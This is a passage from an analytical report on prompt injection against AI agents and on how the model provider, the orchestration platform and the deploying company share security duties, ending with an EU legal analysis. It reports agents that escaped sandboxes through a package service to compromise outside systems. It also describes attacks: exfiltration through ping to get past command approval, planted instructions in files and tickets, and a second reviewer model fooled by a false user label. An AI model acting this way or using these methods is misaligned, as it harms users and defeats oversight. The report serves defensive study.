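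Asking the user whether to trust a folder is a weaker remedy. Anthropic fixed three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files take effect before the user agreed to trust the folder, and Claude Code now waits for that agreement. But someone who starts an agent in their own Downloads folder would probably agree, since the folder is theirs and they may not know what a website has put in it.

### Which layer failed and which layer changed

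In all six cases in the table, a model followed planted text, or would have if the attack had been carried out in full, so the second column lists what else went wrong.

| Case | What failed besides the model | What changed | Same layer? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP, May 2025 | Deployment: a credential for every repository | No patch; Invariant Labs advised narrower permissions | No repair to compare | Demonstration |
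| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Orchestrator: injection filter, link filter and image rule | Microsoft's hosted service | Yes | None known |
| Cline, February 2026 | Deployment: prompt, tools, shared cache and tokens | Deployment, after one failed attempt | Yes | About 4,000 downloads of an unauthorised release |
| Azure DevOps, July 2026 | Tool: unmarked text; deployment: the developer's broad permissions | Unclear | Unclear | None reported |
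| Claude Cowork, 2026 | Orchestrator: a network rule that ignored accounts | Orchestrator: a proxy in the virtual machine | Yes | Reported by a third party |
| Downloads folder, October 2026 | Orchestrator: loading instructions by location | Customer's monitoring blocked one installation | No | Attempt on a real machine, stopped |

If we leave out the model, each repair that shipped went to the layer that had failed. Models also failed in the GitHub, EchoLeak, Cline and Cowork cases by obeying the planted text, but none of the published accounts describes retraining as the repair. This doesn't mean that training is unimportant, because a provider can't retrain a model in a week to close one report, and nobody updates the old advisory when a later model resists the attack.

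An incident can be resolved cleanly only if someone can issue a patch. Microsoft could patch EchoLeak because it ran the whole service. No single company could fix the GitHub leak, because it came from a combination of a non-malicious tool, a model that followed injected instructions and a token with broad access. Counting only published fixes would understate how much the deployer's permissions matter, since a user who narrows a token's access doesn't publish an advisory about it.

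The selection of cases is skewed in the same direction. Researchers look where a company pays for reports or where a famous product will bring attention, and four of these six cases involve software development, which security researchers know well. A retailer's support agent is a less attractive subject. Lists of repaired flaws also omit behaviour that vendors don't count as a flaw. OpenClaw's policy excludes injections that cross no other boundary, and Anthropic called the behaviour in the MCP STDIO dispute expected. Anthropic appears often here partly because it writes openly about its failures and partly because developers use Claude so much. Six cases chosen in this way can show that a kind of failure happens, but not how often.

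### Attacks in the wild

There is less evidence about real attackers than about what researchers can do. In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against agents. The Cline release and the Downloads file show that someone outside a laboratory has tried to turn agents against their users or to profit from a flaw that agents opened. Injection is probable in the Cline case. The injection in the Downloads case is well described, but only a vendor has reported it.

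The shortage of confirmed thefts is not very reassuring, because a successful theft can leave little trace. Anthropic warns that once a poisoned tool result has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. In the Cowork case, the proxy would have recorded traffic to an approved address. If the retailer's agent sent one customer's order history to another, the log would show only that a reply was sent, and the retailer might learn of the leak only from a complaint.

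A test on the live web also suggests that an attacker may not need to write any instructions. Some websites publish files called llms.txt or llms-full.txt that guide AI agents through the site. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) relays a study in which researchers collected 8,265 of these files. Of these, 120 (about 1.5%), each on a different site, referred to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The share of sites affected was somewhat larger, since many sites had both kinds of file.

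The researchers registered a handful of the unclaimed names and published packages under them that only contacted the researchers' server when a machine ran them. Within an hour, a computer at a Fortune 500 company had contacted the server. A few dozen more followed, from large companies and startups. The packages also recorded which programs had led to each installation, including Claude, Codex and Hermes.

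Without intending any attack, the owners of those websites had recommended a package that didn't exist, or no longer did, and the agents took the advice. A filter that looks for malicious instructions would have found none. A model that ranked its sources perfectly could still have installed the package, because a user who asks an agent to set up software usually wants it to follow the documentation. A rule that lets the agent install only packages the company has already approved would have stopped all of these installations, but the company would have to keep its list of approved packages up to date, and the agent would have to wait whenever a developer needed something new.

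## Arguments for placing enforcement at one layer or another

A company that maintains a list of approved packages is doing work that its orchestration platform or model provider might have done. Writers on agent security disagree about whether the company should have to do it. Some put the main duty on the provider, the orchestrator or the deployer, and others divide it among all three. Three ideas from computer science and one from the economics of accidents help test these answers, but they don't all support the same one.

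### Four positions

The argument for enforcement by the provider is that improving a model benefits every product that calls it. If a provider trains its model to disregard instructions in tool results, even products whose developers have never heard of prompt injection benefit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes making models more robust as the dominant viewpoint among researchers, but argues that it isn't enough. Hardly anyone claims that providers can enforce instruction priority alone, and providers themselves say they can't.

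The improvement also reaches only the customers who buy the improved model. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) compares how 27 models responded when an attacker's text presented a forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's task. The 15 flagship models attempted the action 18.9% of the time on average, while the 12 cheaper models, of the kind companies use for high-volume work, attempted it 60.3% of the time. Some flagships did much worse than their group's average. Still, a retailer with 2,000 tickets a day has an obvious financial reason to pick a cheaper model.

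Supporters of enforcement in the orchestrator point out that it handles every input and runs every action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* holds that designers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce explicit rules at the boundary where the agent acts, whatever led it to act. People can read such rules and check them against a specification. Narrowing a rule also never allows an action that the rule used to block, whereas retraining can make a model better at resisting one attack and worse at resisting another.

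Mellafe Zuvic's audit suggests that orchestrators often leave enforcement to others. It covered specific versions of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All three let a developer choose which tools the agent has, but none checks by default whether anyone has authorised a particular call, including its account number or amount. In a demonstration on a mock payment system, LangChain ran a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account.

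Mellafe Zuvic's checker, ScopeGate, blocked the same call, but only because it had a list of the merchant's own accounts. The deployer is the party that has such a list, which is the best reason for making the deployer responsible for enforcement. RK (2026), in *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*, adds that a company can switch to a better model and still have over-broad credentials, missing logs and unchecked hand-offs between agents. RK goes too far in saying that "The model is rarely the weak point", since models obeyed planted text in EchoLeak and several other incidents.

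Others argue that several layers should share enforcement because every layer sometimes fails. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this approach to ordinary computer security, where hardware, operating systems and networks each enforce limits. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an opinion piece by someone at a security company, says nearly all AI vendors told the company's researchers that the flaws they reported were not the vendors' problem. It recommends a shared responsibility model like the one in cloud computing.

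### Which layer knows enough to check

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, asked where designers should put a function in a system built in layers. Their main example is copying a file from computer A to computer B. The file can go wrong when A's disk reads it, when software on either machine copies it, when the network carries it, or when a machine crashes. A perfectly reliable network removes only one of these dangers, so the file-transfer program has to do its own check:

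1. It stores a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents, with the file.
2. After the copy, the program on B reads the file back from its own disk and recalculates the checksum.
3. The program on A compares the two numbers and tries again if they differ.

Once a file transfer program checks that the whole file arrived intact and retries if it didn't, a more reliable network only reduces the number of retries. Saltzer and colleagues conclude that a lower layer can't completely provide a function that depends on what the application knows.

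For the support desk, the equivalent of the checksum is to check the retailer's records to see whether the orders belong to the customer who wrote the ticket. A well-trained model and correct labels make it less likely that the wrong order reaches this check, but they can't replace it. The end-to-end argument therefore favours enforcement by the deployer.

Saltzer and colleagues also describe a case at MIT that resembles the loss of labels between agents. Gateways connected several local networks, and a checksum protected data on each hop between them. Application programmers knew this and assumed the network was reliable, but nothing protected data in a gateway's memory. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Over time it corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings. Likewise, a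 stranger's request enters a hand-off between agents with a valid tool label and leaves with a valid user label, because the error occurs inside the hand-off.

The comparison between files and agents has limits. A program can copy a file again, but a retailer can't take back an order history once a stranger has it, so its check has to come before the reply goes out. Attackers also search for weak points, unlike random faults. Saltzer and colleagues themselves call their argument a guideline and "not an absolute rule". On a network that loses one message in a hundred, a long file would almost never arrive whole at the first attempt, so some reliability is worth adding at lower layers. Model training is worthwhile for the same reason. If a retailer's model proposed a forbidden action on every ticket, the checks would keep the agent safe, but no customer would get an answer.

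### What a checker has to be like

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported on a problem that the US Air Force had with shared computers. People with different security clearances needed to use one machine, and any of them might write a program to read files above their clearance. Anderson's panel recommended a reference monitor that compares every attempt to use data or a program with a list of what the user may do. It set three requirements:

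- Nobody can tamper with the monitor.
- The system always invokes it. Any program that the system exempts from the check becomes part of the security mechanism, and has to meet the other two requirements itself.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A language model would make a poor monitor because an attacker's text can change its decisions and nobody can test it completely. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a monitor that refuses 99% of forbidden requests still leaves the other 1% for an attacker to exploit.

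A whole orchestrator may not be much better. Anderson's panel faulted a Honeywell operating system partly because, with its supporting software, it ran to 200,000–300,000 instructions, too many to analyse. So the best argument for the orchestrator favours a small component inside or beside it. ScopeGate, for example, checks that the tool and any restricted values, such as account numbers, are on their allowlists, that a payment is below a ceiling, and that a call which needs protection against accidental repeats has it. It refuses the call if any check fails or the code hits an error.

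A small component is easier to test. Mellafe Zuvic found that an early version of ScopeGate accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a value computers use for failed calculations, because comparing it with the ceiling didn't exclude it. After the repair, none of 48 hostile inputs got through. An attacker model that saw the reason for each refusal then proposed 29 unauthorised calls over 40 rounds, and ScopeGate refused them all.

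Making sure that every action passes through the monitor is harder. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, which required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not for ping. The address lookup that ping triggers carried secrets to the attacker.

The same paper describes an incident at OpenAI with no outside attacker. OpenAI was testing agents with some safeguards off, in sandboxes that blocked direct connections, but a shared package service could make outside requests for them. The agents used it to reach the internet, compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. An orchestrator that checks only tool calls could miss traffic like this, so whoever runs the machines and the network has to close those routes too.

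### Whose authority the agent is using

A monitor that met all of Anderson's requirements could still approve the wrong action. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at a company that rented out computer time. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write in its own folder, which held its statistics and the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the place for the notes, and the compiler overwrote it.

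The operating system had checked the request and allowed it because the compiler was entitled to write there. The error arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Hardy considers who is to blame and concludes that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company gave the compiler the licence.

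The retailer's agent is in the same position as the compiler when it holds an employee's access to every customer's orders and takes an order number from a stranger. Hardy's solution is a capability, a token that both identifies a thing and permits its use. A user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and could pass one for the billing records only if they already had it. Similarly, a ticket could come with access to only its author's orders, which is roughly how the lookup tool tied to a ticket works. By Hardy's reasoning, whoever grants access, usually the deployer, has most of the responsibility, although the orchestrator has to keep each session's access separate.

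In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally defined freedom from confused deputy attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, the property that the trust labels in FIDES protect. Capabilities and origin labels are therefore more closely related than they look.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi treated accidents partly as a question of cost. In *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, Coleman credits Calabresi's 1970 book with supplying the language of later debate, including the phrase "cheapest cost avoider". Calabresi and Melamed (1972) explain in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* that an efficient rule minimizes the total of accident costs and the costs of avoiding accidents. This suggests putting the cost on the party that can avoid the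 harm most cheaply or, if nobody knows which party that is, on whoever can most cheaply persuade the right party to act. They add that a society may also care about fairness and the distribution of wealth.

That test concerns who should bear a loss, but it also helps to decide who should do the work. Suppose 1,000 retailers use one orchestration platform. If each spends five days working out how the platform labels tickets and compensating for its mistakes, that is 5,000 days of work, and the platform could probably fix the labels in far fewer. Retailers can handle permissions more easily, because the platform would have to learn 1,000 companies' rules about refunds, gifts and shared accounts. Where it isn't clear who should act, the platform is often well placed to press the others to do so, since it deals with both the provider and the retailer, and a small retailer can't do much about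 a provider's standard terms.

All four principles support a narrow lookup tool for the order histories, because it uses the retailer's own knowledge, is small enough to test, ties access to one customer and costs little. They lead to different conclusions about recording where text came from. The end-to-end argument makes this optional, because the retailer has to check the result anyway. The cheapest-avoider test assigns it to the platform, because one repair there serves every customer. Anderson's requirements imply keeping the record where the model can't alter it, while Hardy's approach would make the record less necessary. I find the case for the platform the most convincing, because the deployer of a general-purpose assistant, unlike a support desk with order records, often has nothing to check its replies against.

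The principles also differ on how much failure to accept. Anderson's panel wanted a mechanism that people could certify as secure. Under the cheapest-avoider test, the retailer could accept losing an occasional $20 on a false claim about a broken vase if investigating every claim cost more.

### When two layers miss the same attacks

The arithmetic of shared responsibility looks very good at first. Suppose the model falls for 5% of attacks, and a separate reviewer also misses 5%. The share that gets past both is

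P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(reviewer misses, given that the model missed)

Suppose 5% of attacks fool the model and a reviewer misses 5% of attacks. If the two fail independently, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of attacks succeed. If the reviewer misses exactly the attacks that fool the model, 5% succeed, the same as without a reviewer.

| How often the reviewer misses an attack that fooled the model | Attacks that get past both | Out of 10,000 attacks |
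|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent failures) | 0.25% | 25 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 250 |
| 100% (the same attacks) | 5% | 500 |

He et al. observed a shared failure of this kind in Codex, whose permission reviewer is a second model. An attacker's request reached a subagent as a user message. The reviewer correctly rated the resulting action as high risk, but approved it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The same false label from the orchestrator had misled both the subagent and the reviewer, so the second layer added no protection.

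Layers can also fail together when an attacker works on both. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attackers optimised against each component separately and then got past the model and its guard together. The design-patterns paper that Willison describes says that detectors make attacks harder because an attacker has to deceive both the main model and the detector. That is true when the attacker sends everyone the same attack rather than tailoring it to each layer.

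A deterministic rule fails differently: it blocks every action it covers and none of the rest. A rule that covers 80% of the harmful actions open to an agent may stop far fewer than 80% of attackers, because anyone who learns the rule will choose an action from the remaining 20%. But repeated attempts don't weaken the rule for the actions it covers. An attacker with a 0.25% chance per attempt against a probabilistic defense has a 22% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. The lookup tool, by contrast, blocks the hundredth request for another customer's orders just as it blocked the first, though it doesn't prevent false refund claims.

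Adding a rule to a model therefore usually helps more than adding a second model, as long as the rule doesn't depend on the same labels. In Codex, a rule that allowed any action "requested by the user" would have failed along with the reviewer.

### Answers to the main objections

Many orchestrators are small or open-source projects whose maintainers may lack the resources for security work, but they don't each have to invent a monitor. A deployer can run a check like ScopeGate, which one independent researcher wrote, inside the application, in a separate program beside it, or at a gateway that all the agent's calls pass through. A small project then only has to send every call through the check and stop if the check fails. Tracking origins through summaries and memory is much harder, and I doubt that many volunteers will manage it without a shared library.

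Strict separation of instructions from data would also block tasks that require following instructions found in data, such as learning to use a new API from its documentation. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges more generally that formal limits on actions give strong guarantees but reduce flexibility. Web browsers compromise by running code that a page loads from elsewhere but limiting what that code can reach.

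Qu and colleagues propose something similar for agents. If a user tells an agent to follow a recipe, the user has authorised the recipe's steps, within the scope of what they delegated. The retailer's employee could tell the agent to follow a courier's returns guide, and the guide could then determine which form the agent fills in but not whose orders it reads. Somebody still has to define that scope, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that existing systems usually use a language model to turn a natural-language request into a formal policy, with no guarantee that the policy is correct.

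When responsibility is shared, a duty can be left with nobody, as happened with the data inside MIT's gateways. The cloud industry's shared-responsibility model doesn't solve this for a retailer that rents an orchestrator. In Security Boulevard's version, an organisation that builds agents on an AI model is responsible for system design and data flows, and the model provider is responsible for the model and the platform's safeguards. But the retailer didn't design the orchestrator, and the provider doesn't run it. A separate category for AI platforms fits better because vendors are expected to enforce sandboxing and permissions, though it includes no mention of labels. Each duty needs one named owner, and a default owner if the contract doesn't name one. Other parties can add their own checks without taking over the duty.

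The strongest objection to relying on the provider is that it can't verify labels supplied by others, so its ranking of instructions is only as reliable as the platform's labels. The provider could, however, ask for evidence of who applied them.

### What an agreement between layers would need

The orchestrator could attach to each incoming piece of text a signed record of its source and arrival time. The signature lets the recipient confirm who made the record and that nobody has changed it since. *A2AS* (2025) proposes authenticated prompts, marked boundaries inside the model's context, and certificates that state how an agent may behave. It compares itself to HTTPS, which secures web traffic, and includes a roadmap towards an industry standard. Some of its defences work inside the context window, so they depend on how the model responds.

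A signature can show where content came from, but it doesn't establish that the content is safe. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation from a known maintainer might justify looser limits, but only where a policy allows it. Signatures also can't show which parts of a summary came from which source, so the orchestrator would still have to trust the summary no more than its least trusted source, as FIDES does.

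The second requirement is a rule against raising trust without the user's consent. In the notation of He and colleagues, where P(c) is the level at which text c first entered the agent, every later assembly k would have to satisfy

Pₕₐᵣ⁽ᵏ⁾(c) ≤ P(c), unless the user has agreed to an exception

This has to cover paraphrases too. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* counts text that is similar to the attacker's original (written s_j ≃ s_k) as the same content, but ordinary code can't judge similarity reliably. An orchestrator would do better to assume that anything a model writes after reading a ticket may derive from the ticket, although this brings back the problem of labels spreading to everything.

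The user's consent has to come from outside the transcript, because Codex's reviewer mistook a message from the main agent for the user's approval. A button that only the employee can press would prevent that mistake. It should state what the employee is agreeing to, such as letting the agent follow the courier's guide for returns only, until Friday. Information-flow researchers call this kind of exception an endorsement, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls authorising exceptions securely a longstanding challenge. Approval fatigue would also limit how often the agent could usefully ask.

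Finally, somebody has to test each model with each orchestrator it runs in, since its behavior can differ between them. Two useful tests don't require the tester to find a clever attack. In the first, taken from Mellafe Zuvic's demonstration, the tester feeds the orchestrator a fixed malicious tool call, as if the model had already failed, and checks whether the orchestrator runs it. The second would send harmless marked text through tools, subagents, memory and scheduled tasks, and record how the text is labeled each time it reaches a model.

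Testers would also need to agree on what counts as a failure. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out that existing studies use different agents, attacks and success criteria. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) offers a precise standard for leaks. It compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The agent counts as secure if a prompt injection reveals nothing about the user's data that the reference agent wouldn't reveal. This standard is better than failing an agent whenever its model obeys an injected instruction, because a good monitor may still prevent harm. The standard would not catch a leak that the plan allows even without an injection, so the retailer would still have to check the plan.

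| Part of the agreement | Who has proposed or built some of it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Signed origin labels | *A2AS*; Leong's monitor, for memory records | A shared format that providers and platforms both accept |
| No rise in trust without consent | FIDES and Trident, within a single system; Qu and colleagues, as a principle | A rule that still holds when text passes between companies |
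| Tests of each pair | Mellafe Zuvic, for the orchestrator's half; *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, for the pass mark | A common set of tests, and someone to run them |

None of these is an adopted standard. The tests would be the easiest to start with because they don't require competitors to agree on a format, but each pair of model and orchestrator would need testing. Five models and twenty orchestrators make 100 pairs, and each new model adds another 20. A pass also wouldn't prove that a pair is secure. Anderson's panel warned that when a team of testers fails to break into a system, the only safe conclusion is that its security is unknown.

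The platform is best placed to run the tests because it can see the labels, but it would be evaluating itself. A provider could require platforms to publish the results as a condition of using its API. This is probably the easiest way to get platforms to act, but it would also give a few large providers, some of which sell orchestrators themselves, power over their smaller competitors.

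## What governments and the law assign to each party

Governments could require tests of each model with each orchestrator without giving large providers that power over their competitors. So far they have mostly published advice, and none of it specifies which company must keep a stranger's text correctly labelled. The closest binding rules are European and cover high-risk uses of AI, defective products and personal data. A court dealing with the retailer's leak would have to work out each company's duty from laws that don't mention prompt injection.

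### What the security agencies advise

The most detailed official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). Australia's cyber security centre wrote it with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. CISA (2026), one of the American agencies, announced its release on 1 May. The guidance sorts its recommendations by audience:

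- Developers should structure the model's context with a clear instruction hierarchy and put strict controls on hand-offs between agents.
- Developers and vendors should train agents against attacks, filter inputs for injections and restrict agents to approved tools.
- Vendors and operators should give agents minimal privileges and check every request against a central policy. Designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

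These audiences don't match the three parties. The guidance gives "developers and vendors" one list that includes both training the model against attacks and adding an input filter. Any platform can add a filter, but only a company that can change the model's weights can train it. A provider and a platform could each read the advice on instruction hierarchy as meant for the other, as they could with OpenAI's advice to "developers". The agencies tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly, but don't suggest how to divide it between companies.

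One of the guidance's scenarios is close to the retailer's case. An organisation uses an agent to sort support tickets and look up accounts, and adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its privileges. The system checks permissions only at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on those start-up checks, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies blame the static permissions and weak separation between agents, which suggests they would want the retailer's lookup tool to check each request.

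They also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this could rule out any support agent that opens customers' order histories. I doubt many retailers will follow the advice that strictly, but one that ignores it may have to explain why after a leak.

On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a post by David C that compares prompt injection with SQL injection. David C also advises system designers that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule borrowed from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While the agent reads the stranger's ticket, it could then do only what the stranger may do. The lookup tool tied to a ticket achieves this.

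David C also tells whoever owns the risk to treat injection as a residual risk that no product can remove, and to beware of vendors who claim to "stop" it. If a system can't tolerate that risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. The post recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts. The retailer could do this for lookups, but the platform may be the only party that sees calls that fail before they reach the retailer's database.

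### What NIST has published since January

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) requested information on ways to measure and improve the security of AI agents during development and deployment. Anthropic was among those that replied. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published in May, reported wide agreement that agents bring new threats, that security concerns are holding back adoption, and that ordinary security practices still apply but need adapting. Respondents asked the government for implementation guidance, information-sharing and standards.

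The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and it uses "SI" instead of "AI" in its recent documents. In October it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. It recommends minimal access, a strict list of allowed network destinations where possible, and a monitored gateway for remaining traffic.

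A footnote in the document affects how companies would classify the retailer's leak. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed. An action caused by a prompt injection counts as "instructed", so the agencies don't treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. This makes sense in a document about agents that exceed their instructions on their own. The leak could still qualify as a cybersecurity incident under the older US definition, which covers unlawful threats to the confidentiality of information. But a company that reports only its control incidents could leave out every successful injection.

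NIST's next classification of attacks and defences may at least give the parties a shared vocabulary. NIST released a draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), on 9 November, with comments due by 18 December. According to NIST (2026), this edition focuses on attacks on agents and has a new index for them. NIST is also publishing a series on agents' identity and authorisation, which includes Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). A verified identity can show which agent asked for the order histories, but the platform would also need a record of who wrote the sentence that prompted the request.

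### Who is a provider under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its most demanding rules apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. An ordinary retail support agent isn't on the high-risk list. The Act uses "provider" more broadly than this report has, covering providers of AI systems as well as models. Under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Under the definition reproduced in springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, a deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home for their own email is therefore not a deployer.

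The Act has no role called "orchestrator". A platform that sells a finished agent is probably the provider of an AI system, with the model as one component. A platform that sells only a toolkit looks more like a supplier of components, and the company that builds an agent with it becomes the provider. CERRE, a think tank on European regulation, observes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that real supply chains are often much more complex than the Act's roles.

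For high-risk systems, Article 25 can also turn a customer into a provider. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, on a European Commission site, gives the text as amended in July 2026. A deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market,
- substantially modifies such a system and it remains high-risk, or
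- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The table applies these rules to the retailer. In every row, the company that trained the model remains the provider of that model.

| Situation | Platform | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer rents a finished support agent | Provider of the AI system | Deployer |
| The retailer builds an agent from a paid toolkit and runs it under its own name | Probably a supplier of components | Provider and deployer |
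| The retailer builds the same agent from a free, open-source orchestrator | Supplier, exempt from the written agreement described below | Provider and deployer |
| The retailer uses the rented support agent to rank job applicants | Original provider, which may have to help | Provider of a high-risk system |

In the last case, the platform stops being the provider of that particular system. The amended article requires it to give the retailer technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The list of failure modes could usefully include the ways text loses its label. But the platform is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. I expect many platforms to add this prohibition to their terms, since doing so takes almost no effort.

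Changing the model might also count as a substantial modification. The test is roughly whether the system's original assessment foresaw the change and whether the change affects compliance. A platform that let customers choose among five models would have to assess all five, or a customer who switched models might become the provider.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses, with measures appropriate to the risk. It mentions inputs designed to make a model err, which could well cover prompt injection, but it doesn't mention instruction priority or labels. The duty falls on the system's provider, even if another company trained the model. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, keep the logs it controls and arrange for human oversight.

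Article 25(4) is the closest the Act comes to requiring an agreement between layers. The provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendments added "AI model" to the list of parts. The article exempts tools and components available to the public under a free and open-source licence, except general-purpose models. So a company that built a hiring agent on an open-source orchestrator would be entitled to an agreement with the model's maker but not with the orchestrator's maker, even though the orchestrator assigns the labels.

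### Which texts bind, and from when

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards for compliance were late. The law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the regulation entered into force on 27 July. Leaseurope, an association of leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Slovenia's regulator AKOS confirms the first date for the uses listed in an annex to the Act, which include hiring. The transparency duties have still applied since August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. They require the provider of a support agent to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

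Two other EU laws matter more to the retailer. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products, even if nobody was careless. Each member state has to pass laws to implement it, and it applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already governs customers' personal data.

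| Text | Status | Addressed to | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | Advice | Developers, vendors and operators | May 2026 |
| David C's post | Advice | Mainly designers and risk owners | December 2025 |
| NIST, NSA and CISA's practices | Voluntary | Mainly those who train or evaluate agents | October 2026 |
| NIST's attack taxonomy | Draft reference | Anyone who builds, runs or assesses AI systems | Comments until 18 December 2026 |
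| AI Act, Articles 15 and 25 | Binding for high-risk systems | Providers and their suppliers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Product Liability Directive | Binding through national law | Manufacturers of products and components | Products from 9 December 2026 |
| GDPR | Binding | Companies that control or process personal data | Since 2018 |

A judge deciding whether a company's security was appropriate may still consider what the agencies advised at the time, although the Five Eyes guidance carries a disclaimer that it isn't legal advice.

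### The leak as a product claim

The revised directive counts software as a product, whether a customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. It also covers components, so both the orchestrator and the model could give rise to a claim. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers developed or supplied it outside a commercial activity. The 1985 directive continues to govern products that were already on the market, but a substantial modification can count as a new product, so there may be disputes over which directive applies to a hosted agent that changes every week.

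The retailer's customers would first have trouble showing a harm that the directive compensates. It covers only death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. Copying an order history doesn't destroy or corrupt it, and under the directive's preamble, privacy infringements and purely financial losses don't trigger liability by themselves. A customer could claim if someone used a leaked address to find and attack them. If the retailer printed photo albums and the stranger's ticket made the agent delete a customer's uploaded pictures, that would be destruction of data.

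In a case like the deleted pictures, the customer would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The model's provider could argue that one failure doesn't prove a defect, since both the industry and the agencies say that no model resists every injection. It could also use the defence available to component makers when the defect comes from the design of the larger product.

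The platform would find it harder to defend software that inserted a ticket as a user message. That mistake may happen the same way every time, so an expert could demonstrate it. The platform couldn't reduce its liability to the customer by blaming the attacker, because the directive rules that out when a defect also contributed to the damage.

A retailer that only rents the agent is probably not a manufacturer, so this directive would hardly affect it. If the retailer built the agent, it might be a manufacturer.

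### The leak as a data protection claim

The GDPR is the more natural basis for a claim over the theft of order histories. The retailer is the controller because it decides why and how to use its customers' data. The platform would normally be a processor acting on the retailer's behalf, and the model provider another processor hired by the platform. All three must take appropriate security measures. Customers can claim for financial loss and non-material harm such as distress.

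In a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a leak doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate. But the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate. The retailer would therefore have to justify giving the agent a credential that opened every customer's orders, after several agencies had recommended narrow access. The court also held that a person's fear that their data will be misused can count as damage. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty the GDPR places on processors or went against the controller's lawful instructions.

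| Party | Likely complaint | Who holds the evidence | Main difficulty of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model followed a stranger's instruction | The provider, if it kept the request | Showing that one failure means inadequate security |
| Orchestration platform | The ticket entered as a user message | The platform, which assembled the context | Showing that a correct label would have prevented the leak |
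| Retailer | The agent could read every customer's orders | The retailer | Little, since its own settings show it |

Rerunning the same input may not settle the matter, because a model can answer differently each time and the provider may have withdrawn the version that was used. Some business customers also arrange for the provider to keep no copy of their requests. The Five Eyes guidance warns that fragmented logs and long chains of decisions can make it hard to assign responsibility when several agents have worked on a task.

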